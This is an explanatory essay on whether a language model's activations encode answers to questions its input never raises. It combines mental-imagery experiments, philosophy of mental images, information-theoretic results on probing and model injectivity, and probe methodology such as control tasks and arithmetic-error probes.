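# Do a language model's internal states settle questions it was never asked?

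## What does it mean for a representation to leave a question unsettled?

A large language model takes in a passage of text and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way make up its internal state, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. Often they look for something that the passage mentions. It is harder to tell whether the state also contains an answer to a question that the passage never raises and nobody asks the model. This matters to people who want to inspect a model for things they have not asked it about, such as whether it takes a conversation for a test. If they find no answer, they can conclude little from that until they know whether the state contained one.

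A model reads a one-sentence story in which a person walks into a room and knocks a ball off a table, and it is asked nothing. The story leaves the ball's colour open, and the question is whether the model's state does too. The story comes from a psychology study, *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, in which Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023) had people picture the scene and then asked which details their picture had included. Their results point to a problem that also arises when questioning a model.

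### The numbers inside a model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position in the text. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. The model converts the final activation into its prediction in a step called the readout.

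Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito explain in *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) that training adjusts a network's weights and then leaves them fixed, while activations arise afresh with each input and correspond to that input alone. What a model has learned about balls in general is stored in its weights, while its representation of a particular ball in the input is in its activations.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. In nearly all models that write text it looks backwards only: the vector at a given position can draw on that position and on earlier ones, never on later ones. Write x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens up to position t. The activation at layer ℓ and position t is then a function of those tokens and nothing else:

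h(ℓ, t) = F_ℓ(x₁, …, xₜ)

So the activation at "ball" cannot reflect the table, which comes later in the sentence. If a second sentence said that the ball was red, the activation at the first "ball" would not change, and only activations from "red" onwards could reflect the new information. Similarly, adding "What colour is the ball?" after the story does not change the activations at the text positions (those of the story). The question affects only the activations at the question positions, which come later. If the question came before the story instead, every activation in the story might differ.

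Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the state that represents something, from its content, which is what the state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, an activation is a vehicle. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends these terms to interpretability researchers, who tend to use the word "feature" both for a direction among the activations and for the thing in the world that the direction tracks, such as fur. The distinction matters here because every entry in an activation has a value, but the activation's content may still be incomplete, just as a street map can have every line in its exact place and still give no heights.

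Beckmann and colleagues doubt that such content belongs to the network. They argue that when an engineer reuses one network's activations for another task, the activations are representations for the engineer, and the success of the reuse proves only that they contain relevant material. Theories of content address what could give an activation content of its own, but sorting the cases requires only that a state carry some information and lack other information.

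### Computed, entailed, weighted, unsettled

An answer is *computed* if the model has already worked it out and its state explicitly encodes the result. Suppose the story says the ball was the colour of a ripe tomato, and by the end of the sentence the activation encodes red just as it would if the text had used the word "red". The model has then inferred the colour, and a reader of the state only has to find it.

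An answer is *entailed* if information in the state fixes it but reaching it still takes computation. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard and one of the three psychologists behind the ball experiment, gives an example in Harvard Gazette's *‘Imagination’* (2026). He can hold the calculation 17 times 63 in his head and work it out only if someone needs the result, which computer scientists call lazy evaluation. The product is 1,071 even if nobody works it out. In a version of the story about the ball, a box held one red and one blue ball, the person took one out, and the blue one is still in the box. Those facts fix the colour of the ball on the floor, but a state could encode all of them without encoding that colour.

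Next, suppose the story mentions that the person knocked a snooker ball off the table but doesn't give its colour. A full set has twenty-two balls, fifteen of them red. The state might encode red at about two chances in three, with white and the six other colours sharing the rest. It would then hold *weighted alternatives*, which are several possible answers with their likelihoods, none of them selected.

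The original story does not specify the ball's colour. If the model's state encodes the person, the room, the table and the fall, but no colour for the ball, no facts that would determine one, and no probability distribution over colours, then the question of colour is *unsettled*.

Some cases will not fit neatly under one of these headings. Ullman also gives the example of an imagined strawberry. People asked its colour will probably answer red, though they may not have pictured a colour yet, because they know that strawberries are red. A model stores that kind of knowledge in its weights. A state that encodes "strawberry" does not entail red, because an unripe strawberry is green or white. Red is better described as a default, which the model can supply but the state does not fix. Multiplying 17 by 63 also draws on stored knowledge, but the only possible answer is 1,071. Similarly, a capable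 model can list likely colours for a ball when asked, but this does not show that its state held those weighted alternatives while it was reading the story.

All four terms describe the state rather than the text. The state can settle a question that the text leaves open, because a reader may fill the gap without prompting. Arslan and Kominsky (2025), in *Blind spots in the mind's eye*, showed this with a riddle. A cow lies in the road, the street lights are off, there is no moon, and a truck approaches without headlights, yet the driver easily sees the cow from afar. It is daytime, as the driver's easy view of the cow suggests, but the text never mentions the time of day. Of 38 people who imagined the scene, 35 said they had pictured a time of day, and 19, half of the group, had pictured night. Only eight could explain why the driver saw the cow.

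An answer is *unread* if it is computed or entailed but the tool in use does not recover it. In the example of the ball with the colour of a tomato, suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, on too few examples or at the wrong layer. The probe does no better than chance, but a better probe then finds red. The activation is the same both times, so "unread" describes the tool rather than the activation. With the ball of no particular colour, a better probe cannot help. If it produces a colour anyway, that colour has come from somewhere else, perhaps from the probe's training examples. How much a probe's success or failure can establish needs a separate argument, but the problem is hard because an unread answer and an unsettled question can both produce the same empty result.

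### Columns, tigers and photographs

Long before there were language models, philosophers disputed whether mental images leave some questions unsettled or contain answers that nobody has found yet. In *L'Imaginaire* (1940), Jean-Paul Sartre took up an example from the philosopher Alain. People say they can see the Panthéon in Paris in their mind's eye, but they cannot count the columns of its front, as a visitor standing in the street could. Sartre's explanation is that an imagined object includes "nothing but what I am conscious of" (quoted in New Learning Online's *Sartre on the Imaginary*). If someone imagines columns without imagining how many, the image contains no number, so a sharper inner eye would not find one.

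Sartre calls this quasi-observation, and the handbook chapter *Sartre* explains it with a cube. Someone who sees a cube sees only some of its faces and may be wrong about the others, so it makes sense to walk round it and check. Someone who imagines a cube has already decided that it is one, so turning it in imagination only adds faces that fit that decision and cannot reveal that it was a façade. The chapter also objects to Sartre's stronger claim that we learn nothing from our images, since it seems that people can find out whether a tie suits a shirt by picturing the two together. It defends the narrower claim that picturing them may teach us about real ties and shirts but does not teach us, by observation, how we had imagined them. The chapter calls the results of the relevant psychological experiments inconclusive.

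Only part of Sartre's account applies to language models. A model's representation of a building with columns need not specify how many columns there are. But Sartre also ties the content of an image to what the imaginer is conscious of, so there is nothing more in the image to discover. Nobody is conscious of the many numbers in an activation, and someone who inspects them may well discover something.

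Daniel Dennett made a similar point in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). A person can imagine a striped tiger without the imagined tiger having any definite number of stripes. A photograph of a tiger would have to show a definite number, but the description "a striped tiger" doesn't give one. Dennett took this as a reason to think that imagining is more like describing than like having a picture. Ullman reviews the history of this debate in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, an article about the ball experiments. Defenders of mental pictures, he recalls, replied that people can be just as unsure about the stripes of a real tiger in front of them, so the uncertainty does not distinguish images from sight.

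The step from "no number of stripes" to "no picture" contains a further mistake, which Ned Block called the photographic fallacy. The fallacy is to treat the photograph as the model for all pictures. As Arslan and Kominsky summarise Block, a crude or imperfect image may still be a picture. A stick figure is a picture, for example, even though its shirt has no colour. The same mistake about language models would be to argue that because a state represents a ball, and every ball has a colour, the colour must be somewhere in the state. This does not follow, because a representation of a ball need not specify the ball's colour.

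*How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?* (Fink, 2019) shows that even a sharp and detailed picture can leave such a question open. One can count 13 stripes in its drawing of Tony the Tiger, a cartoon character. But the drawing does not show Tony's lower half or the back of his head, and two of the visible stripes might be the ends of a single one, so it does not determine how many stripes Tony has. The vehicle, the drawing itself, is fully determinate because every line has a definite place, but its content, what it represents, is not. The same may be true of an activation.

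Fink discusses a dreamer who wakes up and cannot say how many stripes the tiger in the dream had. He considers three accounts: the dream image had a definite number that the dreamer does not know, the image had no definite number, or there was no image at all. The first two match the unread answer and the unsettled question respectively, and the dreamer's hesitation alone cannot decide between them because the dreamer would hesitate in either case. Fink adds that the dreamer can rule out 3 stripes and 300, and that the dreamer's confidence might form a bell curve around 60, with no single number given a probability anywhere near one half. This curve describes what the dreamer believes after waking, and the dream itself need not have contained a similar set of weighted alternatives. Fink considers the usual version of the indeterminate-image account the weakest of the three, but he finds that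 neither of the others covers every case and concludes that one has to decide case by case on the evidence.

### What people leave out of a mental picture

For decades this debate had almost no data. Bigelow and colleagues then ran five studies with more than 1,800 participants. They asked people to imagine the person and the ball as vividly as they could, then asked whether each of nine properties had been part of their mental image, including the ball's size and colour, the table's shape, and the person's height and hair colour. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind’s Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78 per cent said that at least two of the nine had not been. The psychologists call this non-commitment, and they found it again with four other scenes.

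People left out some properties far more often than others. Nearly everyone had given the ball a size, but about 80 per cent said that the person's clothes had not been part of the image. Discover's *Why Your Imagination May Be Leaving Out Crucial Details* reports that a strong majority did picture the ball's colour, which makes it a poor example of an omitted property, though it is the stock example in accounts of this research. Vividness made little difference, and people who described their image as very vivid still left out basic properties.

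Ullman's explanation, which he says goes beyond the data, compares the imagination to the software behind a video game. A programmer who wants to show a person knocking a ball off a table first creates the ball and table as objects and gives them sizes and positions, but can leave other properties blank. Drawing the scene is a separate step, and many questions about the scene can be answered without it. He and his colleague Halely Balaban suspect that people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, lack only this drawing step, which would explain why they can still count the windows of their house from memory. On this account, a question is unsettled when the property it concerns was never given a value.

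The last of the five studies changed only the form of the question. Participants described each property in their own words, without the option "No, it was not part of my mental image". They could still have written that they had not thought about it, but almost nobody did. For clothes, 99 per cent gave a description, and one participant supplied a fitted black shirt, ripped light-blue jeans and white shoes with a red streak. If four people in five leave the clothes out, most of these descriptions cannot be reports of something already in the mental image. The participants may have imagined the scene again with clothes, or made the clothes up. Ullman favours confabulation, in which people fill in the detail when asked and believe it was there all along.

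### Never there, or there and lost?

All of this evidence comes from people's reports about their own minds, and a critic could argue that the reports left out details the images contained. People may have imagined the clothes but forgotten them or failed to notice them, just as witnesses fail to notice things in plain view. The full descriptions in the last study would then be accurate.

The third study addressed part of this objection. It added "I don't know", "I don't remember" and "Other" as possible answers, and only about 4 per cent of responses used them. Scientific American concludes that non-commitment has nothing to do with forgetting. Ullman makes a weaker claim, granting that people might have formed rich images and failed to encode some of their properties, though he finds this hard to believe. He is right to grant it, because only people who are aware of a gap in their memory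 would choose the extra options. Someone who pictured a hair colour but never encoded it would have no lost memory to report, and would sincerely answer that it was not part of the image.

Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of mental pictures, suggested briefly showing people a real scene, asking what they had seen, and comparing the gaps in their reports with those in imagined scenes. Ullman proposed much the same experiment and predicted little or no correlation between the two sets of gaps. *Non-commitment in mental imagery is distinct from perceptual inattention*, a follow-up with 3,895 participants, made this comparison in the first of its three experiments. The details people missed in briefly shown pictures did not correlate with the details they left out of their mental images. The other experiments examined how an image develops over time and found that objects and their spatial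 relations came first, then physical properties, then surface details such as colour and texture. This order stayed the same when the experimenters interrupted or constrained the process.

This answers the most natural form of the objection, because different kinds of detail go missing from imagined and real scenes. If imagined scenes were as full as real ones and lost details through the ordinary limits of attention and memory, the same kinds should go missing from both. Details such as clothes and hair could still fade from mental images for reasons that don't apply to sight. The comparison is also across properties, so its strength depends on how many properties it covers, not just on the large number of participants. Still, the order in which images develop supports non-commitment. Surface details come last, so a process that stopped early would leave out just those details.

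Arslan and Kominsky addressed forgetting in a different way. They gave people a short text in which the sun shines into a man's eyes through one window while a cat on the opposite windowsill casts a shadow into the room, which would require a second sun. They then tested memory for the text with eight questions. Twenty of the 40 participants made no mistakes, but 18 of those 20 had missed the contradiction. The samples were small, but *Incoherent mental imagery* (2026) reports the same weakness in a larger sample, in which 35 of 100 people noticed that a couch had appeared in the place of a door. In later experiments in that paper, people rated the vividness of their images at around 4 out of 5, and these ratings were unrelated to whether they had caught the error. These experiments concern contradictions, not omissions, so they do not show that the images lacked any particular detail. They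 do show that an answer can be entailed without being computed, since most people who answered every memory question correctly had what they needed to conclude that the scene was impossible but did not do so.

### When asking creates the answer

When someone looks more closely at a real mountain range, the extra detail comes from light reaching the eye. An imagined range provides no such input, so the extra detail, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* points out, has to come from the person's beliefs, expectations or memories of mountains. Asking participants what an imagined person is wearing can therefore lead them to add clothes to the image, and they may not notice that they have added anything.

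A language model that has read about the ball will also name a colour if asked. It produces the answer at the question positions, where it can draw on the story's activations and everything in its weights. It might therefore answer "red" because the state had already encoded red, because the state held a spread of colours with red in front, or because the state contained no colour and the model supplied a default. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a question that follows the story doesn't change the activations at the text positions. A researcher can go back and examine those activations, whereas a psychologist can't do the same with a participant's first mental image.

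Examining internal states has a similar problem, however, because the tool used to read them can also force an answer. A classifier whose only outputs are red, blue and green has the same defect as a questionnaire that does not offer "not part of my mental image", because it returns a colour for every ball, even when the representation leaves the colour unsettled.

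## Does a model's internal state already contain every answer its input fixes?

A researcher who finds no colour in a model's internal state may suspect that the tool was too weak to detect it. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, limits what even a perfect tool could find. Recent work suggests that language models come very close to this limit. In one sense, then, their states contain every answer the text determines, but that sense is too broad to be very useful.

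### No more than the text

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a property T, written H(T), is the uncertainty about T before any evidence comes in, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between T and a text S is the average amount by which S reduces that uncertainty:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

By the data processing inequality, nothing that someone computes from S alone can carry more information about T than S itself:

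I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text alone, so the inequality applies to them. In the snooker example, if every ball is equally likely to be the one that fell, the story leaves about 1.8 bits of uncertainty about its colour. Even after a hundred layers, the model's state leaves at least that much.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) worked out when a sentence and its activations carry the same amount of information. They studied BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, and assumed that it never gives two different sentences the same activations. The sentence could then, in principle, be recovered from the activations. Since processing cannot add information, the sentence cannot carry more than the activations, just as the activations cannot carry more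 than the sentence. This is a problem for researchers who train probes to look for grammar in BERT, because they could know before running the experiment that the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the representation.

Their own probes were far from perfect. They trained deep networks to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's activations and once from fastText vectors, which depend on the word and ignore its context. If, as they assumed, BERT's activations identify the word, those activations must carry at least as much information as the fastText vectors. Yet in six of the eleven languages their estimate was lower for BERT, by up to 4 per cent of the total uncertainty. They attributed this to limited training data. They concluded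 that the field should measure how easily a reader can extract information, but left it to others to define ease of extraction.

Mutual information can also overstate what a model's state encodes, because it includes everything that a reader who knew every regularity in the world could infer from the state. If the state encodes that a fruit is a strawberry but nothing about colour, such a reader could still infer a good deal about its colour.

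### Different texts, different states

In 2020, it was only an assumption that no two texts share a state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved it for models that generate text in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The theorem covers models that read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and components that are smooth in a technical sense (real-analytic). It assumes that the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts produce the same final activation at their last token.

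The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. A function this smooth is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different states, for instance weights that make an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent does not collapse a region with volume into a set without any.

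Every token is the last token of the text up to that point, so the final activation at "ball" identifies the whole story up to and including that word.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover text with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. It runs the model on candidate tokens for the first position and keeps the one whose activation matches. It then repeats this for each later position, using the tokens already found. A text of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and a search guided by gradients needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. The theorem implies that the last activation alone would be enough, but nobody has an efficient method for that case. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a blind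 search through all 20-token prompts would cover about 10¹⁰² candidates.

The literal answer to this section's question is yes. If the text determines an answer, so does the state, because an ideal reader could recover the text from the state and work the answer out. But the theorem also holds at the start of training, so even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, has states that fix every answer its input fixes. And if a prompt contains the product of two 300-digit primes, the state fixes both primes, though no ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time.

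Nikolaou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion for interpretability, writing that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true of the prompt's words and whatever follows from them, but not of the colour of a ball in a story that never gives it, because neither the prompt nor the state contains that information.

### What rounding does to the claim

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers store rounded ones. The weights a computer can store form a finite set, which has no volume either, so the probability-one guarantee does not strictly apply to actual models. Injectivity also fails over very long prompts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, which is fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token sequences from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Some of these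 sequences must therefore share a last-token state, although nearly all sequences of that length are gibberish.

The evidence for ordinary prompts comes from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two identical states. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical states among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights at only 4 or 8 bits produced no identical states either.

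Rounding the activations is a harsher test because it discards digits from the state that a researcher would read. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions when activations keep 8 bits per number, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The closest pairs also moved closer together as texts grew longer. SIPIT tolerates an error in an activation only if the error is smaller than half the gap between the two closest candidates, so recovery becomes more fragile as the gap narrows, well before any two states coincide.

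Whether a state is invertible thus depends partly on what the inverse has to do. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer, the standard design for language models, are not invertible as functions on arbitrary vectors. Models are invertible only if one restricts the inputs to actual text. As a practical standard, the paper counts a model as invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it. Even this standard is lenient for questions about content, because a successful inversion returns the text, which the researcher usually already has.

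### Information that a reader can use

In a footnote to their complaint that nobody had defined ease of extraction, Pimentel and colleagues allowed one possible exception. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed to measure information relative to a limited reader. A reader here is any procedure that turns a state into probabilities for the possible answers. Let V be a class of readers, for example all linear ones, and write f[x](y) for the probability that reader f gives to answer y when the state is x. The remaining uncertainty for V is the lowest average penalty that its readers can reach:

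H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

A reader pays no penalty when it gives the right answer a probability of one, one bit when it gives it one half, and two bits when it gives it one quarter. Usable information is the difference that access to the state makes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

∅ means that the reader gets no state and has to rely on how common each answer is. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible reader, and it is zero for every V if the state and the answer are statistically independent.

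Between these extremes, it can increase with computation, unlike mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the message, so decrypting it adds no mutual information. But a program that processes ordinary language gets almost no information from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one.

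A language model's layers can similarly make an answer easier to extract from its input. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked it whether a conclusion followed. They trained linear probes on its activations to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, and scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probes reached at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. The prompt was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the processing in the layers between. The probes weren't detecting only logical validity, since one still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without the premises, probably because many of the false conclusions sounded implausible.

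Philosophers and cognitive scientists had already met this problem as the question of when information is explicit. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, tied explicitness to the speed of extraction, so that information is more explicit the less computation a given creature needs to extract it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3,125" pick out the same number, but the phrase is less explicit because the reader has to work out the root. For someone who has memorised the powers of five, the phrase is nearly as explicit as the numeral. The idea works better as a matter of degree than as a strict cut-off. If information counted as explicit only when extracting it took a constant time, hardly any English sentence would qualify, because longer sentences take longer to parse.

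In both accounts, whether information is present depends on the reader. Kirsh counts the work needed to reach an answer, while Xu and colleagues set a limit on that work in advance and measure how well the best reader within that limit predicts the answer. Their measure is an average over many cases, so it can be calculated for a collection of stories in which the ball's colour varies, but not for a single state.

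### Three bits

A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A linear reader computes a score w₀ + w₁a + w₂b and converts it into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function.

To answer a question about a, the reader can put a large weight on a and ignore b. Its penalty then falls towards zero, so it gets the full 1 bit available.

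The next question is whether a equals b. The state fixes the answer, and anyone who sees both numbers can give it. But the scores for the two equal pairs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2w₀, and so do the scores for the two unequal pairs, so the average score is the same whether or not the numbers match, whatever the weights. Because the penalty curve is convex, an uneven spread of scores only raises the average penalty. The best the reader can do is give every pair a probability of one half. Its average penalty is then 1 bit, the same as without the state, so it gains 0 bits from the state.

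A linear classifier can score above chance even when the measured information is zero bits. The rule "equal if a + b − 1 is positive" gets three of the four pairs right, or 75 per cent. But it gives a high probability to the wrong answer for (−1, −1), which raises its average penalty to 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50-50 guess. A result can therefore depend on whether the researcher reports accuracy or information.

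An earlier part of the system could multiply the two numbers and store the product ab as a third coordinate. The product is +1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ, so a linear reader can get 1 bit by putting all its weight on that coordinate. The state as a whole still carries 2 bits.

Finally, let c be another fair coin toss, independent of a and b. No reader can learn anything about c from either version of the state, and by the data processing inequality, no computation on a and b can change this.

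| Question | Linear reader, state (a, b) | Linear reader, state (a, b, ab) | Unrestricted reader, either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Does a equal b? | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| What is c? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the first version of the state, whether a equals b is an entailed answer, and the multiplication turns it into a computed one. The value of c is unsettled. A linear reader of (a, b) gives zero bits for both questions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the entailed case in general terms, as a state with high total information about a property but little that a linear reader can use. An unrestricted reader distinguishes the entailed answer from the unsettled question, but it gives 1 bit for whether a equals b both before and after the multiplication.

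Saying that "the information is there" therefore settles little, because the phrase covers an answer that a model has worked out, an answer it could work out with some effort, and an answer that no computer will ever reach. When the input leaves a question open, the phrase is false if it refers to the actual value of c or to the colour of a real ball that the story does not describe, and misleading if it refers to what the model would reply. Suppose a model encodes no colour while it reads and picks one only when asked, red for some stories and blue for others. If it always gives its most probable reply, an unrestricted reader could recover the story from the state, add the question, run a copy of the model and predict the reply every time. The state would contain complete information about the reply without encoding a colour.

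### Which reader?

Usable information depends on V, the set of allowed readers, so a critic may object that whoever chooses V also chooses the result. For example, a linear reader gets no information from (a, b) about whether the two bits match, while a reader that can multiply the two coordinates gets the full bit. The state is the same in both cases, so saying that it lacks the answer seems to describe how much work we allow the reader to do.

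For a language model, we can limit the question to what the later layers can extract from an internal state, because whatever they cannot extract from it cannot affect what the model writes. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed estimating how much information a component could extract by training a probe with exactly the same design as that component. They trained a probe with the design of an attention head to predict the grammatical structure of sentences. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its syntax tree, and that the probe extracted up to 28.0 of them from BERT, 27.7 from the related model ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, another related model. An untrained network of the same design gave no such result, although it should contain just as much information if there is no limit on how that information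 is extracted. Restricting the probe's design therefore revealed a difference that training had made.

This kind of probe copies the design of an attention head but has new weights, so it measures what such a head could extract with the right weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights of BERT's actual heads instead, none produced anything much like a syntax tree. The model might still build the tree using several heads together, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether it uses the syntactic information at all.

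Even with the model's own weights and readout, there is more than one place to read an answer. In the experiment with premises and conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, so its answers carried no information about validity. Villuri and colleagues also measured the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before it outputs a word. The margin always favoured "yes", but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. A linear probe on an earlier layer reached a higher AUC of 0.964.

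In a second task from Villuri and colleagues, the prompt lists an ant's moves on a grid and then proposes a final position. The moves determine where the ant ends up, and the model's state presumably identifies the prompt, so the state fixes whether that position is correct. For paths of four to six steps, however, the margin scored 0.538 and the best probe 0.581, both close to guessing. With two or three steps, the probe reached 0.704. Villuri and colleagues class the longer paths as cases of absence, meaning that no linear reader finds a verdict at any layer. In this report's terms, the answer is entailed, but the model has apparently not computed it.

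All these tests put the question to the model. Without a question, the later layers at the text positions help predict the next words of the story, and they have no output that represents the colour of the ball or the validity of an argument. Adding a question lets researchers use the model to read its own state, but the model then does further computation at the question positions. A model whose later layers can multiply a and b will correctly answer whether they match, even if the state contained no product before the question came. The model's own layers are therefore a principled choice of reader for finding out what the model could do with a state, but they are too capable to show what it had already computed. For that, researchers use probes that can compute much less.

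## What can a probe show about a question the model was not asked?

A researcher can train a probe to answer a question without asking the model that question. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model works out the colour of a ball while it reads. The researcher first writes several thousand short stories and notes the ball's colour in each. Some stories name the colour, and others only imply it, for example by saying that the ball is the colour of a ripe tomato. The researcher then runs the model on every story without asking it anything, and saves the activation at one layer and one position, such as layer 20 at the final full stop. Finally, the researcher lists each activation in a table beside the correct colour.

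The model's weights stay fixed from here on, and only the probe learns. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the activation h by a grid of weights A, which has one row for each colour, adds a constant for each colour, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

P(colour | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the right colours in the training stories. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is trained the same way, but it has one or more layers of intermediate units between the activation and the scores, so it can detect combinations of numbers that a linear probe misses. The researcher then tests the probe on new stories and repeats the procedure for other layers and positions of the language model.

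If the test stories resemble the training stories too closely, the probe may have learned little more than the stories' wording. In their experiment with premises and conclusions, Villuri and colleagues guarded against this by training on 29 of 30 argument patterns and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each pattern. They also used only the training patterns to choose which layer to read, because trying many layers and reporting the best test score makes a result look better than it is.

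This procedure works badly when the story doesn't give the ball's colour. There is no right answer to score the probe against, but the probe must still output a colour. Adding a "not given" label may not solve this, because the probe could learn the label by detecting that the story has no colour word, which would not show whether the model has filled in a colour. Probes can provide evidence that a question is unsettled only by failing to find an answer, and such a failure is evidence only if a similar probe would have succeeded had the answer been there. Successful probes also have problems, which are discussed first.

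### Reading the answer or learning the task

In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes to find parts of speech, sentence structure and other properties in the activations of language models, often with high accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of this accuracy came from what the probes themselves had learned. A probe for parts of speech may just memorize which label goes with each word. To use an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it can learn that the activation for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without using anything the model has computed about the word's role in the sentence.

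Hewitt and Liang used a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from a set of 45, the same number as the real part-of-speech tags, and kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. The model could not have encoded these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

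They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 intermediate units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the MLP could learn almost any labelling of the words. Cutting the intermediate units to ten lowered its control accuracy to 80.6 per cent and its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

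Other researchers disputed what selectivity measures. Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks are too unlike language. A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so the best possible solver simply memorises the tags, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. This should not happen if the control task measures only the probe's capacity, so selectivity must also depend on how easily the activations reveal each word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that penalises complex probes, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability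 research for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the solution to probes with too much capacity.

Control tasks have a more serious limitation for questions the model was not asked. They expose a probe that memorises but can miss one that calculates. Suppose an activation encodes two numbers, and a researcher trains a probe to predict their sum. In the control task, each pair of numbers gets a random label, so what the probe learns doesn't help with new pairs and its accuracy on them stays near chance. But a probe that reads the two numbers and adds them will predict the sums of new pairs correctly. It will look highly selective even if the model never added the numbers, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model computed the sum.

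### Sums that the model gets wrong

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had to deal with this possibility. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, additions such as 652 + 185 and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it answered. Unlike the reader of a story, the model had been asked the question. But it got many sums wrong, so they could look separately for the answer it was about to give and for the correct one. Using 800 sums, half of which the model got right, they trained probes to predict the first digit of each answer. In the last few layers, the better probes recovered the first digit of the model's answer in about 92 per cent of cases and that of the correct answer in more than 90 per cent.

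Either the activations contained the correct sum, or the probes had read the two numbers and added them. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where MLP probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. A probe that did its own addition should have been able to find the sum there too. But the probes found it reliably only in much deeper layers, so the processing in between had contributed something. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the correct sum than that the model represented it cleanly.

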